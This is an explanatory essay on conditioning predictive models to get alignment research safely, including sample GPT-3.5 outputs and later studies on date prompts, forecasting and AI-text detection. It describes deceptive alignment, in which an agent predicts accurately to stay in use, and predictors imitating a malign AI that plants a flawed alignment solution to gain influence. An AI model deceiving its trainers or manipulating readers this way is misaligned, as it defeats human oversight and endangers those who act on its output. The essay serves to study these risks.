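# Conditioning predictive models to get useful information from AI safely, and the objections to it

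## What a predictive model is and what conditioning asks of it

A predictive model is an AI system that takes in observations and outputs probabilities for the next one. The observations can be words on a page, frames from a security camera or anything else that people can record. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, start out as predictive models of text. Since about 2022, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have asked whether a very capable predictor could supply valuable work, such as scientific research, without anyone building an AI that pursues goals in the world. Their method, which they call conditioning the model, is to describe a situation in which people would have written something useful, then read what the model predicts they wrote. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger,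 Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gave the fullest account of the method and a long list of ways it could fail, some of them potentially fatal.

### How a language model learns to predict

Pre-training is the longest stage of building a language model. Developers collect a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each guess is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 1%.

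If "tea" follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, forecasting those percentages gives the lowest possible average for this penalty. Statisticians call such a penalty a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the probabilities you believe gives you the best expected score, as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given the opening of a news story, it writes more of the story, but it may follow a question with four more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, where a score determines which outputs become more frequent. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score reflects how highly people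 rate an output. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that pre-training uses the vast majority of the computing, and guessed that fine-tuning mostly directs abilities the base model already has. They left open whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF.

To predict text well, a model needs some representation of the writer's surroundings as well as of the writer, because what people write depends on where they are, what has just happened and whom they are answering. Hubinger and colleagues expect the model to represent things close to the writer in fine detail and things further away more coarsely, where extra precision would barely improve its predictions.

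### Predictors and agents

A predictor and an agent could have exactly the same knowledge of the world, but a predictor selects its outputs for their probability, while an agent, in the sense that matters here, selects them for their effects. Hubinger and colleagues make this difference precise by asking what a system tracks in the world and how it uses that to choose an output. A predictor tracks a stream of data and outputs the likely next item. An agent that aims to maximise the number of paperclips would track that number and output whatever it expected to raise it.

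The predictor and the paperclip agent could also behave identically in training. If the paperclip agent expects that accurate predictions will keep it in use, and that being in use will later lead to more paperclips, it will predict accurately for now. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. A good score on a prediction task therefore cannot establish that a model is a predictor.

A pure predictor also has to be myopic, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction available and never makes one prediction worse to make a later one easier. Such a model would not take over the world's computers to forecast better. It could still produce the plans of someone who would, if the text so far made such a person the likely author.

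Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the paper, argued in *The Case for Predictive Models* (2024) that any agent that chooses actions by their consequences must already contain a predictor to foresee them. Conversely, adding a modest amount of software to propose actions and rate their predicted results turns a predictor into an agent. He concluded that very capable predictors and very capable agents would by default arrive together. A laboratory with a very capable predictor would then have to choose to use it only for prediction.

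### Conditioning as inference

Conditioning a predictive model means fixing some observations and asking what would accompany or follow them. The simplest way to do this is to write a prompt, which the model continues as if that text existed in the world. Fine-tuning may be another way. Either way, the prediction involves inferring the hidden circumstances that probably produced the fixed observations, then working out what else people would observe in those circumstances.

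Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the backward step with buried treasure. Suppose somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow. Digging does not put treasure in the ground, so it was almost certainly there yesterday. Evidence about tomorrow can therefore change what one should think about yesterday, even though causes run only forwards in time.

Some invented numbers show both steps. Take ten million versions of tomorrow, all equally likely on today's evidence. In ten of them a newspaper reports a find and the treasure is real. In one, the newspaper reports a find that somebody faked. In all the others there is no report. Now fix the report as an observation. Eleven versions remain, and in ten of them, or 91%, treasure lay under the city yesterday. Going forwards again, a quarrel over ownership becomes a likely story for next week and a retraction an unlikely one. In symbols, with o for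 the fixed observation, s for a possible hidden state of the world and x for the further observation in question:

P(s | o) ∝ P(o | s) × P(s)

P(x | o) = Σ P(x | s, o) × P(s | o), summing over every s

The first line is the backward step (Bayes' rule) and the second is the forward one.

The condition selects among possibilities that the model already represents, and doesn't change anything in Toronto or elsewhere. The pseudonymous researcher janus had described language models as "multiverse generators" for this reason. Hubinger and colleagues adopt the phrase but warn that the branches exist only in the model's expectations.

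Conditioning is attractive for research because it can make the model fill in a long stretch of hidden work. A user could condition the model on an observation of a scientist starting a project and ask it to predict an observation of the results one year later. To predict the results well, the model has to infer what the scientist would have thought and done in between.

However, the model may infer something the user didn't have in mind. The paper's example is Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with more information would rule that out, since he grew up in the Bay Area, and might infer an earthquake instead. The better-informed model could therefore predict a world with a disaster in it when the user only wanted Hubinger to live somewhere else.

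When Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues published the paper in instalments on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, one reader objected that the picture of hidden states and backward inference was an extremely strong claim and probably untrue. A co-author replied that both were "just conceptual handles" and did not expect to find them inside a model. On this reading, the equations describe the answers a good predictor should give, not how a neural network computes them.

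### The camera and the diamond

A predictive model has access to the world only through its data. Hubinger and colleagues call the whole process that turns events into data a "camera". For a language model, the camera includes the people who write about an event and publish the text, the program that collects the page, the filter that keeps it, and the software that cuts it into tokens. If an event leaves no trace in this process, nobody can learn about it from the model or use it as a condition. Conditioning on a label such as a date or a web address has the same limit, because labels are also recorded data, and people can mistype or forge them.

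The paper illustrates this problem with an example from "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a 2021 report by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and colleagues. A camera points at a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the camera will show. In one future, the diamond stays where it is. In another, a thief takes it and places a screen in front of the lens so that the picture still shows a diamond. The correct prediction is the same in both cases, so the model's output won't reveal the theft even if the model has inferred that it will happen.

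Conditioning on the picture rules out a thief who leaves the stand empty, but not one who uses a screen to fool the camera. The picture would almost certainly look the same whether the diamond was safe or had been stolen that way, so seeing it doesn't change the relative odds of the two explanations. If the theft with the screen was a thousand times less likely than the safe diamond before, it still is afterwards. A second camera in the corridor would shift the odds, unless the thief had dealt with that one too.

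Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition an observation conditional. A user can ask for a world in which the camera shows a diamond, but not for one in which the diamond is there. The user can specify a fact only to the extent that some set of observations implies it.

Christiano and colleagues worried mainly about planning. If people used the predictor to choose whichever action led to the most happy faces on camera, they might get a world that only looked happy on camera. They proposed extracting the model's latent knowledge, its internal picture of what is really happening. Hubinger and colleagues assume that nobody knows how to do this, and look for safe uses of a predictor without it. Their answer, as *The Case for Predictive Models* explains it, is to use the model only for situations in which people are confident that the record matches the facts.

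Future systems may not fit this picture exactly. A commenter under Hudson's post pointed out that the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects models of images and sound to predict a compressed internal representation instead of the raw recording. Such a prediction might be more like a belief about the vault than a photograph of it. The hard part would then be translating the representation into words without creating an incentive to deceive.

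### The proposal and its limit

Hubinger and colleagues propose having the model predict people doing difficult work in a world without AI, either now or in the future. Their running example is alignment research, though they think other equally hard tasks would raise the same problems. They restrict the predictions to people because they consider text by people, even very unusual people, fairly safe to read. They do not consider text by AI systems similarly safe, because some of those systems could be malign, meaning that their aims conflict with people's and that they would deceive people to achieve them.

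The proposal needs a model that is actually a predictor, and whose "camera" is a definite physical process, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", rather than any source that might have generated the same data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that training could produce such a model mainly because prediction is a simple goal. A system that already represents the world needs little extra to encode "predict the next observation", but much more to encode "satisfy human preferences". Training is therefore less likely to produce a model with some other, simpler goal. The paper describes this as the easiest version of the problem of getting the intended goal from training, among known approaches that might be both safe and competitive, but says it is still likely to be hard.

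Conditioning a predictive model may sound like imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy what certain people do. The safety argument is much the same, since both methods aim at human outputs. But Hubinger and colleagues see no reason why a pure imitator should exceed the people it copies, whereas a predictor can output the work of people who appear nowhere in its data, if the condition implies that such people exist. A modest condition might be that a particular researcher slept well and is in a good mood. Researchers do far better work on their best days than on their worst, so a long run of predicted best days could be more valuable than the real person's output. A bolder condition might give a large team several years to work. The two methods are less distinct than their names suggest, because next-token training is itself a kind of copying. The difference depends on the model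 having learned what produces the text and being able to apply that to people it has never encountered.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* sets a ceiling on the abilities that conditioning can safely get out of a model. This ceiling, labeled "max human", is whatever any group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. The model infers what would explain a condition, and if the condition demands an achievement beyond any conceivable human society, an AI becomes practically the only explanation. The model will then predict an AI, however the condition is worded. The paper therefore expects conditioning to matter for a limited period. While models are weak, any way of using them is safe. Later, careful conditioning may get dangerous abilities out safely, but the paper identifies no safe method beyond the max-human level. Its hope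 is that the first models able to transform society will have abilities below the ceiling, and that people can use those models to help align the more powerful ones that follow.

In their paper's abstract, Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning the safest method yet known for getting "human-level and slightly superhuman" abilities out of language models and similar systems. "Slightly superhuman" refers to performance on individual tasks, and the paper's conclusion sets the upper limit at what any human or group of humans could plausibly produce. They say the method does not scale to arbitrarily capable models. Their safety claim is also comparative, so the method could be the safest known and still be dangerous. They support the claim almost entirely with conceptual argument, illustrated by a few sample outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models.

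### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of writing on internet forums. In the essay "Simulators" (2022), janus argued that a model whose only objective is prediction can produce characters who pursue almost any objective. Hubinger and colleagues rely on this when they say that users can steer a predictor towards many different ends. Jermyn explored possible conditions in a series of posts in 2022, including one in which a natural disaster destroys computer-chip factories and so delays advanced AI. Jermyn, Hubinger, Johannes Treutlein, Hudson and Kate Woolverton combined these ideas in the paper of early 2023. Hubinger had begun the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research non-profit, and by then worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He was already the lead author of the paper that introduced deceptive alignment. Hudson thinks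 this background shaped the approach, which is to pick a goal that discourages deception and then look for a use for it, whereas most researchers pick a goal they like and then worry about deception.

When Hudson restated the paper's case in April 2024, he reported that reactions had been mostly positive but that there had been little discussion, and that even its authors had mostly turned to other work. Another alignment researcher had been surprised to hear that he was still pursuing it. Hudson suspected that this was partly because of the paper's size, since it had to both establish predictive models as a subject and propose conditioning as a way to use them. He wanted readers to treat the two separately. Only conditioning requires a model to predict hypothetical worlds. People could also write their own plans, have a predictor forecast the results, and judge those results themselves.

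One commenter on Hudson's post still thought about the paper "quite a lot" and expected the problems it raises to be among the major ones if future AI systems resembled present ones. Another accepted that language models might generalise roughly as the paper describes, even after reinforcement learning, but called its safety proposal "extremely dubious". Hudson asked for the reasons and received a list.

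## Asking for a solution to the alignment problem

The simplest condition to try is a title. Hubinger and colleagues prompted text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned with human feedback, with the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". They set the temperature to zero, so the model output its most probable token at every step. The continuation began with a statement that there is unfortunately no single solution, followed by general advice about defining a system's goals and taking ethics into account.

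This is a good prediction. Nobody had solved the alignment problem by early 2023, so a page with that title would most likely have been an essay about what a solution might involve.

Hubinger and colleagues then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, which published the report about the diamond in the vault. This time the sample described a report that "presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem" and listed what it would cover, including "a set of principles and strategies", but it contained no principles or strategies.

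The label made a research group the likely author. A group that gives a technical report such a title will at least claim to have a solution, so the regretful essay became improbable. The label did much less to separate working solutions from failed ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 imaginable documents with the bare title, 950 deny that a solution exists, 49 offer one that fails and one offers a solution that works. If the label removed all 950 denials, failed solutions would still outnumber the working one by 49 to 1, or by somewhat less if ARC makes fewer false claims than other authors.

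A predictive model outputs what is likely under its condition, whether or not it is good. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an earlier essay written under Hubinger's guidance, gives the example of conditioning on a large number of paperclips, where the likely result is that a person buys a lot of them from a shop. Likewise, a model that could write a better alignment report will write an ordinary one if the condition makes an ordinary one likely. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether the ARC text was the model's best attempt.

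The two samples came from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has long since replaced with later models. Because it was fine-tuned, it may not have been a pure predictor. The original base model, davinci, mostly repeated itself or recited memorised text at temperature zero, although it also seemed to predict a paper that would not deliver what its title promised. Each published sample was the first one generated, not the best of many, but there was only one for each prompt. The paper once had a different second example, which added a future date instead of the ARC label. Hubinger and colleagues withdrew it after their own tests left them unsure that the date had any effect.

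### How a prompt can miss

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which might be the most important document in the field or an April Fools' joke on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. Such jokes are far more common than definitive textbooks, so a good predictor would lean towards the joke. Hubinger and colleagues propose adding observations that a joke would not produce: the post is still up several days later, it did not appear on 1 April, other experts have published detailed analyses of it, reliable newspapers have covered it, and alignment researchers have cryptographically signed statements that the solution is valid. They call this "getting more cameras" and expect it to solve the problem in the long run.

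The model might also treat the text as a prompt, since the internet contains many prompts that people have written for language models. When an observation is improbable enough, the most likely explanation is that somebody made it up to get an answer from a model. The model would then likely continue with more of the prompt, such as further instructions or a longer version of the question. Even a model that faithfully predicts the web could do this, by taking the text to be from an online collection of prompts.

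One remedy would be to disguise the prompt, for instance by training a second model to tell genuine documents from prompts and using only prompts that it classifies as genuine. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. They cite RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. When they wrote, nobody had found the primes, but anyone given them could check them with one multiplication. A real document from the future might contain such facts, which nobody today can forge. The user could leave them out, but would have to be sure of leaving out everything of the kind. The alternative is a model that identifies the text as a prompt but still outputs what would follow if it were genuine. Hubinger and colleagues find this plausible but are quite uncertain that training would produce it.

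The model can also end up predicting itself. Language models write one token at a time and add each token to the input for the next, so after a page or two, the model is conditioning mostly on its own text. If it recognises that text as its own, the correct prediction for the next token is whatever the model itself outputs. Any output would then be correct, so accuracy no longer favours one continuation over another and nobody can predict what the model will write. This matters only if the model is better at recognising its own text than at producing text that passes for real, and Hubinger and colleagues expect that it often will be.

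They don't regard continuing prompts or self-prediction as a safety problem in itself. A model that answers a question with a longer question has no commercial value, so they expected AI companies to fix both failures anyway. Today's chat assistants do answer questions, which suggests the companies largely succeeded, though by fine-tuning.

A condition can also contradict itself. If a user supplies a video in which objects subtly break the laws of physics, the sensible inference is that it comes from an animated film. People in the predicted scene may also become suspicious. Suppose a company wants to be run by Bill Gates and has a model write interviews in which he answers its business questions. As the questions become more specific, a realistic Gates might realize that someone was using his answers to run a company and suspect that he was in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues don't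 know how he would react.

### A document dated 2050

Alignment research in 2050 will presumably be far ahead of today's, so a user might ask a predictive model for an Alignment Forum post from that year. The condition would also be more plausible, since a solution is more likely to exist by 2050 than now.

The problem with using a 2050 date is that every page with that date in a 2022 dataset is a story, a scenario or a mistake. A model trained on those pages has good evidence that such a page was written no later than 2022. To predict a genuine document from 2050, it would have to give real weight to the possibility that its data will one day include pages written after all the ones it has seen.

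Hubinger and colleagues don't think this possibility is absurd. Training sets already mix text from many years, developers sometimes fine-tune an old model on newer data, and a model can't be certain when the collection of its data stopped. How the model interprets a later date in the prompt depends on the "camera" it has learned to predict. If that camera stops collecting data on a fixed day, a prompt with a later date can only represent text that somebody wrote before that day.

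A model confined to the present will only write what somebody alive today might plausibly have written, even if it could do better. If the user insists on something more impressive, the most likely author may be an AI, which is the danger behind the next case. Predicting the future carries a similar danger, since the future probably contains more AI. Hubinger and colleagues take no position on whether predicting the present or the future is better.

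Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly did not predict the future. GPT-3.5 tended to write as if in the present, and would use "today" to mean the actual present even in a text with a future date. They also showed text-davinci-002, an earlier GPT-3.5 model, excerpts from newspaper articles and asked whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022, even when nothing else in it indicated the year.

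The results were inconsistent, though. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections when the report was dated to odd-numbered years, in which the United States holds no midterms, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues gave no success rates and drew only a weak conclusion, that the model treated text about the future as fiction. The missed clues could also mean that the model was bad at judging authenticity. A model's judgment of whether a text is authentic may also differ from what it assumes when it continues a text.

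Researchers at Stanford have since found a more precise way to measure which year a model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models sentence openings such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied present is the year in which the past tense stops being more likely. Across 13 base models, that year fell on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

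They then tried to move the models' implied present by prompting them with a sentence stating the current year, using every year from 1900 to 2250. A small version of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had been fine-tuned with prompts of this kind. When asked for the year, it gave the stated one 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time, and its implied present always stayed between 2019 and 2030. If a user tells such a model that the year is 2050, it will usually agree and then write about 2035 as if it were still in the future.

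Larger models did better, but not steadily. The 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 always gave the stated year and matched it in tense for 53.3% of the years, while the 9-billion-parameter version matched it in tense for 1.1%. No other model that van Adrichem and colleagues tested reached 40%. Fine-tuning did not reliably help either. When they trained eight copies of OLMo 2 on data with every year shifted by a fixed amount, only one copy's tense matched the new year exactly. The copy trained with a 200-year shift gave the year as 2223 but still used tenses as if it were 2022.

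Choosing between "was" and "will" is much simpler than writing a research paper, and the largest AI systems may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a model can follow a condition in one part of its output and ignore it in another, so a reader who saw only the correct date at the top of the page would think that the condition had worked.

Models may need special training to make real predictions of the future. *Time-R1* (2025) describes a model trained specifically to estimate when events after its 2023 cutoff would happen, on the premise that language models do not normally generalise beyond their training period. Hubinger and colleagues had also expected that developers could train models to predict the future even if they don't do so by default. One way, discussed in a later case, is to attach dates and sources to the training text.

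### Stories about the future and real forecasts

A prompt set at a future date is easier to judge once that date has passed. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, tested such prompts in mid-2023, when OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of ChatGPT's training data. They asked ChatGPT about events of 2022 in two ways, by directly requesting a prediction and by requesting a scene set after the event, such as a family watching the Academy Awards or Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewing the past year's figures in a speech. Two research assistants ran each prompt 100 times in total.

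With GPT-4, the stories did much better. Will Smith won Best Actor in all of them and Jessica Chastain won Best Actress in 42%, although they got Best Picture wrong. Direct prompts often did worse than random guessing on the awards, and ChatGPT refused to answer them on the economic data. The fictional Powell's inflation figures were closer to what American consumers had expected in a University of Michigan survey than to actual inflation. That is roughly what one would hope for from a model with information up to 2021. The stories may also have helped mainly by getting round the refusals, as Pham and Cunningham suspected.

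Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found the opposite with newer models. She gave 12 models 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events in the second half of 2024, together with summaries of recent news. In one version, the models gave a probability, and in the other, they wrote a dialogue between the forecasting experts Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, set on the day the answer became known. Lu had to insist in the prompt that the two are never wrong, because otherwise some dialogues had them discussing a forecast they had missed, which is a likely conversation but not a useful prediction.

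She scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the main set of 334 questions, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the script. The table compares o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with expert forecasters Metaculus had paid to answer some of the same questions.

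| Questions | o3, asked directly | o3, writing a script | Experts, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 (334) | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.157 (157 questions) |
| October to December 2024 (130) | 0.138 | 0.154 | 0.122 (41 questions) |

Lu's conclusion that the experts were far ahead of o3 rests on comparing the experts' median score on a question (0.0225) with o3's average over questions (0.1352). A few bad misses raise an average a lot but barely affect a median. When averages are compared, o3 is ahead in the first period and behind in the second. The experts answered fewer than half of the questions, so neither comparison is fully reliable. The results are consistent with o3 forecasting about as well as good human forecasters, and they do not establish a large gap in either direction. They also don't cover any model released since mid-2025.

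They also do not fully exclude the possibility that some models had seen the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways this happens. Developers publish a cutoff date to tell users when a model's knowledge becomes unreliable, but they do not guarantee that the model knows nothing after that date. GPT-4o, with an official cutoff of October 2023, claimed to know of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When a prompt told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their November meeting. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed such a meeting in October.

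Paleka and colleagues recommend a gap of a few months between the official cutoff and the first question. Lu's questions began on 4 July 2024, while the official cutoff was 31 May for o3 and 1 July for one of the DeepSeek models. For the second set of questions, she did guard against leaks through the news by collecting the articles on the day each question opened, and the direct scores barely changed.

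Other leaks come from the questions themselves. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so if the tester already knows the result, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way. Search engines also leak later information. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned articles about the US Electoral College, an association that hardly existed before the riot of January 2021. Models may also copy human forecasts that they find online, so comparing them with those humans is circular. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that cleaning the test questions can't remove answers that a model stored during training.

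Forecasts of single events are only part of what conditioning needs. A user who asks what people would write if something were true is asking a conditional question, and Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models' answers to such questions fit together. If P and Q are two events, a coherent forecaster's probabilities F must satisfy

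F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q)

A model that gives P a 50% chance, and Q a 60% chance if P happens, should give a 30% chance of both happening. If it gives 45% instead, someone could bet against it and profit whatever happens. The test counts a violation as serious when it is at least as bad as giving two opposing parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed this check on 41% of the question sets drawn from forecasting websites and on 66% of those written from news articles.

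Across the models the researchers tested, consistency on this check correlated with accuracy on real questions, at 0.92 for the website questions and 0.71 for the news questions. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign when nobody can know the answers yet. But consistency can't replace checking forecasts against the answers. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to be consistent on a particular check, the model did better on that check but didn't reliably forecast better. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, so the failure rates may well be lower now.

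*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), which is mainly about forecasts that change what they forecast, distinguishes conditions that can occur from counterfactual ones. Scientists forecast future temperatures for several levels of air pollution, but the world will follow only one path, and only the forecast for that path can be checked against what happens. A report in which ARC solves alignment in 2023 describes a path the world didn't take, so nobody can check it directly, even if models improve. A model's good results on ordinary forecasts are still some reason to trust such a report.

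### Knowing which condition a prompt imposes

A commenter who listed objections under Hudson's post argued that conditioning is safer than ordinary fine-tuning only if people know exactly which condition they have set. If they revise a prompt repeatedly and keep whichever version gives the best result, they are selecting for output that looks good without knowing why that prompt worked better. Reinforcement learning does the same with a numerical score, so conditioning loses its safety advantage if people find their conditions this way in practice. The commenter also doubted that conditions people do understand would be as useful as ordinary training.

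The GPT-3.5 example shows that a prompt can succeed without making it clear why it worked. "ARC Technical Report" may have implied more capable authors, or merely a kind of document that opens by announcing its results. The output is consistent with both explanations, but only the first is relevant to getting better research.

Forecasting researchers can check their prompts by scoring the resulting forecasts against what happened. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) lists many candidate prompts, including one that asks the model to recall a similar past event and one that places the model a year in the future, when the outcome "has definitely occurred". A proposed solution to alignment can't be scored this way, so readers can judge it only by how convincing it looks.

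The comparison with reinforcement learning does exaggerate the amount of selection involved. Choosing the best of sixteen drafts takes no more selection than four yes-or-no decisions, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model over a very large number of scored outputs. Lighter selection is less likely to find text that fools its readers. A prompt is also short and anyone can read it, unlike a change to billions of numbers inside a model. But people can read a prompt without knowing what a model will infer from it. The sentence giving OLMo 2 the year was clear, yet it changed the model's answer about the date without changing the model's grammar.

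Hubinger and colleagues could reply that specifying more leaves fewer explanations open. Dates and web addresses would help most if the model's training text had always included accurate ones. This reply is right in principle. Hudson mostly accepted the criticism for current models and based his argument on more capable ones.

The experiments suggest caution about adding text to a prompt. When Pham and Cunningham added the true fact that Russia had invaded Ukraine, Powell's imagined figures for inflation and unemployment in 2022 became less accurate. In Lu's test, setting the scene after the event lowered accuracy for nearly every model, even though the news articles stayed the same. Text-davinci-002 accepted the snow despite the July date in its prompt. These models were weaker than today's, and better ones may use such details properly. If so, the remedy becomes more reliable as models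 improve, but users would still need to test whether a given model uses them properly.

A more capable model is also better able to detect that a text is a prompt. Endorsements, news reports and expert reviews all make it less likely that the text is a joke, but together they describe an event that almost certainly did not happen and that anyone writing a prompt could easily invent. Details added to rule out fiction therefore make it more likely that the whole text is a prompt. Signed endorsements don't solve this, because the user would have to persuade researchers to sign a statement they know to be false, and once researchers do that for prompts, their signatures stop being evidence.

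The commenter is therefore right about conditions set by prompting alone, at least for a request as improbable as a full solution to alignment. More modest conditions work better. A prompt that asks for a competent researcher's next paper describes something that happens every week, so the model is less likely to infer some other explanation for the prompt, and people can compare its predictions with the papers researchers later write.

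## Asking for research from a world without advanced AI

Even a prompt that rules out jokes and essays can lead a model to predict the wrong author. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 the heading "The future of AI" at temperature zero. It wrote a bland article about jobs and misuse, ending with a line that credited "an AI writer". When they instead asked for the author right after the heading, before any article, the model answered "Sophia". The model may have inferred an AI author from the style of the article it had written, or it may have learned that such closing credits are typical of AI articles. OpenAI's fine-tuning could also have taught it to identify itself as an AI, so the sample proves little. It still worried Hubinger and colleagues, because their case for safety depends on the model predicting people rather than AIs.

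### Why better work points to an AI author

Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking a predictive model for excellent work becomes more dangerous as AI improves, because the model becomes more likely to predict an AI's work rather than a person's. In their chess example, a model is conditioned on an exceptionally strong game. The most likely players are grandmasters if the date is 1990 but programs if it is 2022, because by then the best programs played better than any person.

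In research mathematics, as in chess, impressive work is becoming evidence of AI involvement. A model trained on text up to 2020 would attribute the proof of a long-open conjecture to human mathematicians, but one trained on text from 2026 also has to consider AI authors, since AI systems now prove new results too. The harder the theorem and the faster the proof appeared, the more likely an AI author becomes.

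An AI author is dangerous if it is malign. Suppose a user conditions on a full solution to the alignment problem appearing within a year. People are very unlikely to find one that quickly. A malign AI is also unlikely to take control and publish a fake solution, but a good predictor has to compare the two possibilities, and the fake solution may be more likely.

Such an AI would need some reason to publish alignment research. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a 2022 Alignment Forum post by james.lucassen and evhub (Hubinger's user name), suggests one. An AI that had taken over its own world could guess that people in other possible worlds would ask predictors for research and then use what they read. Faking that research, even for a thousand years, would use little of its resources and might give it influence over worlds where it doesn't exist. Even if most malign AIs wouldn't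 bother, Hubinger and colleagues argue, the danger is present as long as some would and the predictor has learned this. The AI exists only in the model's prediction, but people would read the actual text and might build what it recommends.

A predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent to do harm by imitating a malign AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human alignment researcher who tries as hard as possible to act as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, even though the researcher is only human, and hundreds of such people could threaten humanity. The model only needs to understand, as people already do, that malign AIs could exist and what they might attempt. It doesn't need examples of their writing. An improbable condition raises the probability the model assigns to a malign author, so models could begin predicting such authors before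 any exist.

However, a weak predictor can only write manipulation it can devise. It could produce a plausible research plan with a hidden flaw, and competent readers might find the flaw. Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading a predicted superintelligence's output is always fatal. That assumption is sensible for planning around very capable models, but it overstates the danger from models whose mistakes people can still catch.

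### How well models recognise AI text

The argument requires a model to treat AI systems as possible authors, and the model's training data now give it good reason to. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrected for the detection software's errors. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

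The figure includes pages on which AI only edited a person's writing, and ordinary AI text is not malign. But the prevalence of AI text does raise the starting probability that any page has an AI author. The share was 11.6% on the few hundred sites most central to the web's link network, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least central sites. Conditioning on one of the most central sites rather than one of the least central would therefore improve the odds of a purely human page about threefold, which is a small gain if the quality of the requested work makes an AI author a thousand times more likely.

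Models have also become good at identifying AI text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models who had written a document's words and who had supplied its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) got both answers right 27% of the time, GPT-5.2 (2025) 59%, and Claude Fable 5.2 91%. Across the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability.

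When they changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, each of three leading models changed at most four of its verdicts on where the words or the ideas came from. If prediction works the same way, an early date in a prompt will do little to make a model attribute AI-sounding text to a person. They also tested stories that people had written in their own words from an AI's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the source of the ideas in 98% of these, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. A human writing style therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will infer a human source.

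Asking a model who wrote something may not reveal which author it is predicting, though. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports tests of language models on German textbook summaries, newspaper passages and short chats. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could separate AI text from human text. But when asked directly, both base and fine-tuned models gave answers that did not reflect this information, and several leaned towards the wrong answer. Desai and colleagues got better answers, possibly because they tested newer systems and asked for reasons as well as verdicts. A base model could still be continuing a text as an AI's work while answering that a person wrote it.

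The evidence that models recognise their own writing is weaker. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most of ten models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text, mainly because they rarely said yes, and they did no better than chance at naming which of the ten had written it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and describes mixed results, including one experiment in which models simply chose whichever answer they thought best.

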